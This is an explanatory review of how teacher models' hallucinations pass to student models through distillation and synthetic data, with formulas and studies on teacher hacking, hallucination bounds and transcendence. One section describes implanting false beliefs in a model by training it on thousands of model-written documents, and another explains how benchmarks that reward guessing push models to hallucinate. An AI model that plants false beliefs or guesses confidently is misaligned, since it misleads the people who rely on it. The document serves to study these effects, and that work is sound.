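# How Teacher Models' Hallucinations and Factual Errors Pass to Student Models

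## How a teacher's false statement reaches a student

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, drawing each word from the probabilities it assigns to all possible next words. Developers train the model by running it over a great deal of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. People used to write nearly all of this text, but other language models now write much of it, especially for the later stages of training, and some of what they write is false. The new model may learn a false statement or override it with what it has learned from other text. It may in turn write training text for another model.

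The *teacher* is the model that writes the text, and the *student* is the model that trains on it. *Synthetic data* is training text that a model wrote. *Distillation* means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, or the probabilities behind them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "distillation" only when the teacher is the stronger model and the developer wants to transfer its abilities. That is the usual picture, but the procedure works the same way when the student is as large as the teacher or larger. Synthetic datasets have grown from around 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in Stanford's Alpaca, which held 52,000 examples in 2023, to on the order of 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 in 2025, according to Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lambert judges that model-written answers have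 largely replaced human ones as the material from which models learn to follow instructions.

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

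### Three routes for one sentence

In a similar invented case, Ilse Marrant, a modestly famous hydrologist, was born in 1947, but a teacher model writes, "Ilse Marrant was born in 1952."

The shortest route for a false statement is direct distillation, in which a developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student on the resulting pairs. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of distillation's energy use, describes a common method in which the researchers keep the questions of an existing dataset and replace its answers with the teacher's. If the original answer was correctly 1947 and the teacher gives another year, the replacement removes the correct year from the student's training data as well as adding a wrong one. The researchers run the teacher once per dataset and reuse its answers for students of every size, so an error in those answers goes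 to all of them.

The sentence can also reach the student through a generated pretraining corpus. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from all kinds of running text. A developer short of good text may have a teacher write articles, textbook chapters or dialogues. Here the teacher gives Marrant's birth year without being asked about her, as an aside in a chapter on measuring river flow, where a reviewer checking for wrong answers to questions would have no reason to look. If 1952 is the teacher's best guess, the same year may appear in every chapter that mentions her.

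In the third route, no developer chooses the teacher. Someone has a chatbot write a short biography of Marrant and posts it on a website. A year later, a crawler collects the page, and it enters the training text of a student whose developers do not know that a model wrote it. Ordinary crawling is enough for this to happen, but how often it does is an empirical question.

### What training does with the sentence

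On all three routes the student can meet the false year as plain text, and then the same formula governs what it learns. For a text made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that follow a prompt $x$ (which may be empty), the next-word loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for the token that actually comes next, given everything before it. Training changes the student so as to make this number smaller, which means making the text more probable.

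Suppose that each year is a single token and that, before training, the student gives 1947 a probability of 0.30 and 1952 a probability of 0.02, with the rest spread over other years. The loss on the false year, 1952, is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, compared with about 1.2 on the true year, 1947. Training on the false year pushes the student's raw score for 1952 up in proportion to 1 − 0.02, or 0.98, and its score for 1947 down in proportion to 0.30, as the derivative of the loss shows. The downward push on the true year is therefore stronger when the student initially gave that year a higher probability.

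A developer with access to the teacher's inner workings can use *soft labels*, the teacher's full probabilities over possible next words, in place of one sampled text. Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities. At each position the loss is now a cross-entropy, which Lambert splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k q(k)\log p(k) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q(k)\log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}.$$

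The first part, $H(q)$, measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are and does not depend on the student. Training can therefore reduce only the second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher gives 1952 a probability of 0.60 and 1947 a probability of 0.10, the upward push on the false year is 0.58 and the downward push on the true one is 0.20, both smaller than before. A student that reaches the minimum will write 1952 six times in ten, copying both the teacher's error and its uncertainty.

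When a student trains on a teacher's text alone, the teacher's uncertainty can be lost. Suppose the teacher assigns 1952 a probability of 60 percent. If the student trains on many sampled answers to the same question, about six in ten will give 1952, and the student will learn much the same thing as it would from soft labels. But a method that Lambert traces to Kim and Rush in 2016 keeps only one high-probability output per prompt, so an answer with a 60 percent probability can become a training target of 100 percent. The biography on the website has the same defect because it gives one year without qualification.

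Neither formula contains a term for truth, only terms for words and the probabilities that the two models give them. Both formulas keep the same form if 1952 and 1947 are swapped throughout, so training cannot single out the false sentence for being false. The student will not necessarily learn the false year, though. The loss is a sum over all the training text, so if nine sentences with the same wording give 1947 and one gives 1952, the best-fitting probability for 1952 is one in ten. Earlier training, which sets the student's starting probabilities, can also favor the correct year, as can any filtering of the text by the developer.

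Some recent recipes can pass a teacher's error to the student without the teacher writing anything. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Lambert reports that leading models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use variants of this method. In one standard implementation, the reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. With the numbers above, a student that writes the correct year gets a reward of ln(0.10/0.30), or about −1.1, which is a penalty. If it writes 1952, it gets about +3.4.

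Developers adopted this method because a student trained only on the teacher's texts practises continuing the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. After one odd word, the student is continuing text unlike any it trained on, which makes another mistake more likely. Some of a student's false statements therefore don't come from the teacher, and comparing error rates alone cannot separate these from inherited ones.

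### Why a good teacher still errs

A better teacher, trained on cleaner text, could still have produced the wrong year. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that such errors can occur even if the training data contain no errors and the world does not change. The proof covers only *arbitrary* facts, those that no rule would let anyone work out, such as Marrant's birth year. It gives no reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that do follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

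The argument depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if statements it gives a certain probability occur in natural text about that often. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because if a model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low, rescaling them could reduce its loss.

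Now ask how much of the world's future text will state facts that were absent from the training data. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good answers this from the training data alone: it is the share of observations that occurred exactly once. If many facts have turned up only once so far, many others have presumably not turned up yet. A calibrated model must reserve about that much probability for statements it has not seen, since a model that confined itself to familiar statements would be overconfident in them. But among unseen statements it has nothing by which to tell true from false, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all the reserved probability therefore lands on falsehoods. In symbols, with $n$ training documents and with probability of at least 99 percent,

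$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The third term on the right is small only when each true fact has many false variants. Kalai and Vempala had in mind facts such as who ate what, where and when, which have an enormous number of false variants. A birthday has only 364 wrong values for each right one, which makes the term 0.82 and the bound nearly vacuous. For a birth year with a hundred candidates, the term exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous. *Innovation* (2026) adds that without the assumption that unseen statements are equally probable on average, the bound also becomes vacuous once the corpus grows too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

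Kalai and colleagues fixed most of this in 2025. Their version subtracts two divided by the number of possible wrong answers, for arbitrary questions that have a single right answer and also accept "I don't know" as valid. That is about half a percentage point for birthdays and two points for Marrant's birth year. This leads to their rule of thumb that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a *base model* (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They also give a calibrated learning method whose error rate is close to the share of facts that appear once, so the floor cannot be raised much.

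Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination varies with the share of facts seen only once in training, using data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. In simple word-pair models trained on film data, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50 percent as that share went from zero to 100 percent. This is half the slope one might naively expect, but the bound allows for it because miscalibration also rose. They then trained small neural models on 10,000 invented biographies and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. Deliberately worsening calibration, by repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training, cut hallucination by roughly 40 percent in one model, T5-Small. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased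 hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. The link between one-off facts and hallucination looks solid in these experiments, but the evidence for repetition as a remedy looks much weaker, and the models are tiny by present standards.

All of this concerns a teacher trained on perfect data. Its student trains on data that includes the teacher's hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues expect error rates above their floor when training data contains errors. They list the copying of such errors ("garbage in, garbage out") as a separate cause of false output.

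A model can answer "I don't know" instead of hallucinating, and the training that follows pretraining is meant to encourage this where it is appropriate. Kalai and colleagues attribute the poor results to the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a benchmark, a teacher that is 60 percent confident in the answer "1952" expects 0.6 points for guessing and zero for abstaining, and even a 1 percent chance of being right would make the guess worthwhile. They propose announcing a confidence threshold and setting the penalty for errors to match. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same guess has an expected score of −3. Until graders adopt a scheme like this, developers who select models by these scores will favour models that guess, and a student taught by one receives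 "1952" where it might have received an admission of ignorance.

### What it means for a model to believe the date

Saying that a student has come to "believe" the false year describes its behaviour and makes no claim about an inner life. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) treats belief as a matter of degree, called belief depth. It examines whether a model uses a claim in loosely related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles those of statements it learned as true.

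The easiest measurement is a *direct probe*. The experimenter asks the student when Marrant was born, or compares the probabilities it gives to 1947 and 1952 after the words "Ilse Marrant was born in". The student may have learned the year only for that exact wording, so a more careful experimenter also tries paraphrases, such as "What is Marrant's year of birth?" and "In which year did Marrant's life begin?" The experimenter can also test free writing by having the student write a biography and checking which year appears in it, if any. Miao and Kearns measured prompted recall and free writing separately and warn that a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

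The most demanding tests involve decisions that depend on the fact without mentioning it. If asked to plan a party for Marrant's 65th birthday, a student that has absorbed the error will book a hall for 2017 instead of 2012. Slocum and colleagues built tests of this kind around false claims, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F). They had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance.

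Their method of implanting the claims is a concentrated version of the generated-corpus route. For each false claim, they had a language model write documents in many genres, then trained an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 of them mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Across 24 false claims, the trained models generally used the falsehood in tasks and indirect reasoning, unless it was egregious, and mostly kept to it when told that they had just been trained on something false. Models that were only given the claim in their instructions also used it in tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. A stray sentence about a hydrologist would never be repeated in anything like 40,000 documents, so the experiment shows that model-written text can implant a belief, but not how little text is enough. The scoring also somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two groups,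 since another model judged the answers and the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones.

The tests sometimes give conflicting results, and a direct probe can be especially misleading. One of the trained models had learned a false law, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistakes in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

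## The view that students inherit their teachers' errors

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would make all of its teacher's mistakes, and training moves the student towards perfect copying. On this view, a developer who trains on model-written text should expect the student to inherit the teacher's errors along with its abilities, because the loss rewards matching the teacher's text whether or not it is correct. The student can learn a particular false claim, such as that Ilse Marrant was born in 1952, or the habit of giving a birth year for people it has no information about. It can learn this habit even from a teacher whose answers are all correct.

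### Copying particular mistakes

To test whether imitation carries a student away from the truth, researchers need a known truth to compare it with, but nobody can specify the correct probability of every sentence in ordinary text. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) therefore used a third model, the *oracle*, whose outputs counted as correct by definition. The oracle had 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the teachers and students had between 77 million and 800 million. The researchers first trained teacher and student on a fairly small set of the oracle's answers. They then trained the student on the teacher's soft labels for a much larger set of prompts for summarization, translation and other tasks. Throughout, they measured the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle on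 prompts kept out of training.

As the student made 50 passes over the same set of teacher-written texts, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but it got closer to the oracle only at first and then moved away. Tiapkin and colleagues call this *teacher hacking*. The student kept getting closer to the teacher even on prompts it had never seen, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

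The drift did not occur when either the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for every pass, and it was not a problem in the first one to three passes over fixed data. It got worse when the researchers used fewer prompts with more answers to each, keeping the number of texts constant. A developer without an oracle can still watch for the drift by plotting the student's distance from the teacher on logarithmic axes. With fresh data, this distance fell along a straight line, and hacking coincided with a departure from that line.

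Teacher hacking is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it does not remove the teacher's errors. A student trained on fresh data still approaches the teacher, and if it matched the teacher exactly, it would be just as far from the oracle as the teacher is. The experiment also compared whole probability distributions, so it does not show how many false statements the extra distance corresponds to.

Letting the student write the text also has a weakness, because the teacher may go along with the student's mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a teacher continue 85 of its student's wrong solutions from various points, all on problems the teacher usually solved. As the student's portion grew longer, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from 82 to 29 percent, and the share that ended on the student's wrong answer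 rose from 1 to 35 percent. When asked to criticize the same text, the teacher still pointed out real errors about as reliably as before.

A teacher's scores can also mislead. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the training penalties for right and wrong solutions that a small Qwen3 model had written to the same question. On SuperGPQA, a general-knowledge test, the wrong solution got the smaller penalty for 60 to 66 percent of questions, and the largest of the three teachers did worst. On mathematics, the figure was 35 to 39 percent. These figures measure only the teacher's signal, and a student might still learn something better from the rest of its training.

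The best evidence from large bodies of real text comes from machine translation. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained large teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, had them translate the same source sentences, and trained smaller students on those translations. They also trained baseline models of the same size as the students on the original human data, so any difference between student and baseline must come from the teacher's translations.

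The students translated better than the baselines on average, but they also memorized more of the original data, even though they saw only the roughly 18 percent of the original translations that their teacher had reproduced word for word. They reproduced 3.4 percent more of the original translations exactly than the baselines did, and their rate of *extractive memorization* was 57 percent higher. In extractive memorization, a model completes a translation from its training data after reading at most three quarters of the source sentence. The students also memorized the teacher's own output. One student read "Electrical industry in Dominican" and produced a German translation that ended in "AmarillasLatinas.net", a website name from the missing part of the sentence. The teacher did not add the name when it read the same fragment.

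Dankers and Raunak counted two kinds of hallucination, both breakdowns in translation. In the first, a phrase repeats ten times or more. Students did this 31 percent more often than baselines on average, though the increase varied widely between language pairs and was absent for Polish to English. Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the teachers did it less than the students or the baselines. In the second kind, a model gives the same translation for at least five different sentences. This fits inheritance better, because the teachers did it most, the baselines least, and the students fell in between. Both kinds are rare, and neither is quite like a factual error such as a wrong birth year.

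Dankers and Raunak then changed only the teacher, giving it a short extra round of training on 500,000 examples that it already translated confidently and almost exactly. Its students' repeated phrases fell by 59 percent. Extra training on random examples had no such benefit. This is good evidence that some of the students' failures come from the teacher. However, on the worst of the original data, the students translated better than both the teachers and the baselines, and they reproduced very little of what the teacher had written with low confidence.

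Counts like these don't measure whether a student makes the *same* mistakes as its teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested this directly in models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in physics experiments. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than an identical student trained without a teacher. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added, except on jets where the student would have done better than the teacher if trained alone. On those jets, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes. These are not language models, but the result shows that distillation can pass on a teacher's errors and still make the student more accurate.

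The case for inheritance is weakest for specific falsehoods in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student writes. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with a teacher that produced lists of items and was trained to sometimes replace the seventh item's ID with a made-up ten-token string. The teacher wrote the string in 18.5 percent of samples, but after 42 training steps, its students had not written it once in thousands of samples. The teacher can only correct what the student writes, so a student that never produces the opening of the false string gets no training on the rest of it. With one of the two losses tested, students did inherit a tendency to depart from a real ID at that point in the list.

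The other loss was *reverse KL divergence*, which lies behind the token rewards described earlier. It swaps the two models in the usual formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)},$$

where $p$ is still the student and $q$ the teacher. Each word now counts in proportion to the student's probability for it. Suppose that the teacher gives a year a probability of 0.60 and the student gives it 0.0001. Under the ordinary, or *forward*, divergence, the upward push on that year is about 0.60. Under the reverse divergence it is around 0.001, so the student will hardly ever learn the year, whether it is true or false.

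*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) shows that a student can learn the form of its teacher's answers without learning the facts. A small Qwen3 model had to answer questions that required a chain of factual lookups, using facts that its teacher knew. After training with reverse KL, it wrote out every step in the right format and marked its final answer properly, but most of the individual lookups were wrong. Training with forward KL from the same teacher instead taught it the correct facts.

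### Answering without knowing

A similar thing can happen in plain training on a teacher's text. Suppose a student has never encountered Ilse Marrant, and it admits ignorance half the time when asked for the birth year of someone it doesn't know. The teacher answers with a year. Training on that answer pushes down the admission of ignorance in proportion to its probability, 0.5, and the same happens for every other unfamiliar person in the dataset. A thousand such examples contain many different years, but they all push the student away from "I don't know". The student may learn to name a year well before it learns which year goes with which person.

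The argument applies even when the teacher is right. If the teacher correctly writes 1947, a student that doesn't know the answer still gets practice in answering anyway. The honest reply for that student would be "I don't know", but the teacher's text reflects what the teacher knows.

Two older results fit this account. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the students picked up its style but not its factual accuracy. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training questions whose answers were new to the model. The model learned these answers slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them.

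That rise needn't come from guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. They trained models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they did not, and tested them on other facts they had known before training but were not trained on. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93 percent and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

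Kaplan and colleagues found that learning new facts about invented places did more damage when the places' names resembled real ones, which would not be expected if the model were simply learning to answer regardless. They assigned each invented place to a country. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After learning a million of the city-like names, the model lost 39 points of accuracy on real places. With codes, it never lost more than 4 points. At 10,000 new facts, names that mixed real fragments with code caused losses between those of the other two types.

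They explain this as interference in a shared memory. Write $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ for the model's internal representations of two places. When the model learns that the new place is in country $a$, its score for any country $y$ as the location of the old place changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a-\bar u\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle .$$

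Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the directions representing the two countries in the model, and $\bar u$ is the average direction of its current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the model's representations of the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece nudges the model's prediction for Milan towards Greece because it represents the two places similarly, whereas a random code overlaps with Milan much less. The formula applies whether or not the new fact is true. Learning a false year for Marrant could therefore disturb the student's answers about people it represents similarly to Marrant, though a single fact would have only a tiny effect.

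This is strong evidence against guessing as the main cause of the damage that Kaplan and colleagues measured. It doesn't settle whether models also learn to guess, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly. Their test would not detect a student that used to admit it didn't know a stranger's birth year but now invents one.

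Their remedy is itself a form of distillation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that distillation inherently causes errors. They saved a copy of the model early in training and penalized the model for moving away from the copy's probabilities as it learned the new facts. This reduced the drop in accuracy on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. They also tested the method on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a model-written dataset. Ordinary training lowered the model's accuracy on facts by 2.6 points from its starting level, while training with the saved copy raised it by 3.1 points.

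Confidence is easier to trace from teacher to student when the model has to state it as a number. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied methods in which one model is both teacher and student. The model sees extra material, such as a worked solution, when it acts as teacher, but only the question when it acts as student, and it learns to match the teacher's answer and stated confidence. The solution makes the teacher nearly always right and nearly always certain, and the student copies that certainty without having the solution.

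Let $\mu(x)$ be the chance that the student answers question $x$ correctly by itself, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the chance when it also sees the helpful material $z$. A well-calibrated student would report $\mu(x)$ as its confidence, but its training target is closer to $\mu_T(x,z)$, which is higher on average because the material helps. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose having the student answer each question several times before training, then replacing the teacher's stated confidence with the share of answers the student got right.

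On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stated an average confidence of 90 percent before distillation and 97 percent after one standard method. With the correction, it stated 38 percent, about 12 points below its accuracy. The standard method also raised accuracy from 31 to 49 percent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 59 points to 48. Stated confidence rose and overconfidence fell in all eight reported comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two methods. The teacher's certainty does pass to the student, but these figures don't support the stronger claim that distillation makes a model more overconfident.

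### What soft labels carry and sampled text loses

A student can also end up more certain than its teacher, because a single sampled answer does not show how likely the teacher was to give it. Sampling a few more answers restores some of the uncertainty. If the teacher gives 1952 a probability of 0.60 and the developer samples three answers, all three will be 1952 only about 22 percent of the time (0.6 cubed). In most other cases, the student is trained on at least two different years for the same person and can learn that the date is uncertain.

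Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested this on biomedical questions with GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student. When the students trained on one sampled answer per question, their answers varied less than the teacher's. Training on three answers per question raised the students' similarity score against the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.346, and Cui and Pei also report less hallucination. However, in another experiment in the same paper, 20 students trained on identical teacher outputs gave answers that varied slightly more than the teacher's, so the reduced variation is not a settled result. Both models are also old and very small, and sentence similarity is a poor guide to whether a detail such as a date is right.

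Soft labels avoid the sampling problem. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) compared students trained on an instruction dataset alone with students that also received soft labels from a larger model of the same family. The students then summarized news articles, and an automatic checker judged whether each article supported its summary. With the heaviest weighting of soft labels tested for each model, the share of supported summaries rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. If teachers mainly passed on their errors, adding one should have lowered that share.

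These gains are small, and several are within the variation between training runs. A different automatic measure fell in some of the same comparisons. The test also measured faithfulness to an article that the student could read, so it has little bearing on Marrant, whose birth year the student would have to recall.

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant difference in hallucinations between students trained on data from two different teachers. If the teacher's errors were decisive, the difference should have been large. Both students were versions of Llama-3-8B, trained to answer questions about a Samsung television from passages of its manual. One learned from question-answer pairs written by GPT-4o and the other from pairs written by Llama-3-8B itself, with GPT-4o correcting both sets. Human judges read 100 answers from each student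 and found hallucinations in 9 from GPT-4o's student and 7 from the self-taught one. On an automatic measure, the manual supported 91.2 and 92.1 percent of their claims respectively. The test was too small for either difference to mean much, and GPT-4o's student did slightly better on a larger set of questions, though again not significantly.

GPT-4o cleaned both datasets, so both students learned from its judgement of what the manual supports. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the teacher is irrelevant, but it does suggest that a stronger teacher adds little once someone has checked the answers against the source.

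Lewis and colleagues suspected that a model learns more easily from text in its own style. They tested this with two mixtures, each half GPT-4o's pairs and half Llama's. One favoured pairs that were relatively predictable to the untrained Llama model, and the other favoured less predictable pairs. The model trained on the less predictable mixture made more unsupported claims (11.7 percent against 9.0, a statistically significant difference). Gekhman and colleagues found a similar effect with unfamiliar facts, but in this test every answer was based on a passage of the manual.

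They also tried to undo the model's habit of answering even when it lacked the necessary information. They took 100 of the training questions, paired each with the wrong passage from the manual, and had Llama write a reply explaining that the passage did not contain the answer. After the self-taught model also trained on these examples, the judges rated 91 of its 100 answers as good, up from 82. Five of the nine additional good answers correctly stated that the manual did not contain the answer.

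## The view that students can correct and surpass their teachers

Some students outperform their teachers, as the translation models did on the worst of their training data. Researchers who expect this argue that a teacher's correct answers tend to follow patterns, while its mistakes often don't. A student that learns mainly the patterns will therefore pick up more of the teacher's correct answers than of its mistakes.

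### The most likely answer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this argument a precise form. They call the sources of the training data experts, and they say that a model *transcends* its experts if its average score is higher than the best expert's. In their basic setting, $k$ experts answer the same questions equally often, and a student with unlimited data learns the average of their probabilities:

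$$\bar f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x),$$

where $f_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. A student that samples its answers from $\bar f$ cannot transcend. Its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average is never higher than the highest score in it.

The student can still improve if it samples at a lower *temperature*, a setting $\tau$ that the user chooses when generating text. In most language models, it effectively raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

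Suppose that on every question the student gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent and eight wrong answers 5 percent each. At a temperature of 1, it is right 60 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36 for the right answer and a total of 0.02 for the wrong ones, so the student is right about 95 percent of the time. Near zero, it is almost always right. This would be true even if the right answer had only 20 percent and sixteen wrong answers had 5 percent each, because the right answer would still be the most likely one. But if a single wrong answer had the 60 percent, lowering the temperature to near zero would make the student wrong almost every time.

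Zhang and colleagues proved that a student outperforms its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would outperform that expert by always giving its most likely answer. The proof assumes that training data is unlimited, that the student can represent any set of probabilities, and that every test question could have come up in training.

The simplest case that meets the condition is a single expert who knows every answer but sometimes picks one at random. The student learns the expert's probabilities, and lowering the student's temperature removes the random picks. This is useful if the expert is a person, because a person's random errors can't be removed by changing a setting. If the teacher is a language model, the developer could lower the teacher's temperature and get the same result without training a student. A student therefore improves on that result only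 if it combines what different teachers know or applies what it learned on some questions to others.

A student can be much more accurate than any of its teachers if it learns from several of them. Suppose there are five teachers and 100 possible birth years for each person. Each teacher gives the correct birth year for a different fifth of the people and picks a year at random for the rest. Each teacher is then right about 21 percent of the time, and lowering its temperature doesn't help, because it gives all 100 years equal probability when it is guessing. But for each person, the average of the five teachers' probabilities is 0.208 for the right year and 0.008 for each wrong year. A student that has learned this average and gives its most likely answer is right about everyone.

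### Chess players better than their examples

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on the written moves of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below one of three cutoffs, which were 1000, 1300 and 1500 on Lichess's scale of playing strength. The models never received board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

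At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They surpassed the players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not surpass the players in its data at any temperature.

Low temperature helped mainly in a small number of positions. The researchers had Stockfish evaluate positions from 100 games by the weakest-trained model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways. If so, the blunders are spread over many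 moves and the good move is still the most common.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was less varied, and stronger players did choose from a narrower range of moves in positions that came up often. On this account, random mistakes explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. Three models provide only weak evidence for this. The two successful models both stopped at about 1500, so the limit may instead be how well such a small network can play without seeing the board.

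They also had existing language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages at different temperatures, and the answers were better at lower temperatures. This supports the claim about temperature, but the experiment didn't compare students with their teachers, and the answers were in the passages.

### Voting, specializing and combining

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to factual knowledge and distinguished three ways a student can surpass its sources. In *denoising*, the sources make different mistakes on the same questions, and the student in effect adopts the majority answer. In *selection*, each source writes mostly about what it knows, so the student learns each subject mainly from the sources that know it. In *generalization*, the student combines what several sources know to answer a question that none of them could answer.

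They tested all three with a network of roughly 54,500 invented facts about 25,000 fictional people, places and other things. The facts were structured like real ones from Wikidata, a public database, but used made-up names so that they could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Simulated experts each wrote short paragraphs from their own partly wrong version of the network, and the researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs.

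To test denoising, each expert was given a random share of the facts and a false version of every other fact, and the mistakes were drawn independently. With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, a GPT-2 model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Adding experts helped because their mistakes differed. Real language models may not differ enough in their mistakes to produce the same benefit.

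Selection can work even without lowering the temperature. Suppose that one teacher is right about 90 percent of hydrologists and 10 percent of painters, and another teacher has the opposite strengths. Each is right half the time on an even mixture of the two. If each writes 80 percent of the text about its own speciality, a student that samples from what it has read will be right 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If both write equally about everything, this falls back to 50 percent. Abreu and colleagues express the condition for two experts $a$ and $b$ as

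$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is an expert's expected score on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the text about $x$ that the expert wrote. On average, the better expert on a question has to be the one who writes more about it.

In the experiment, an expert who was right about a share $s$ of the facts in an area included each of those facts, right or wrong, in a paragraph with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 1, an expert who knew nothing about an area never wrote about it. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the same expert wrote down a fifth of its false facts. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect even when each knew just 1 percent of the network. Selection is supposed to work even when non-experts share misconceptions, but the experiment's description doesn't mention giving the experts any, so some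 of this success may have come from voting.

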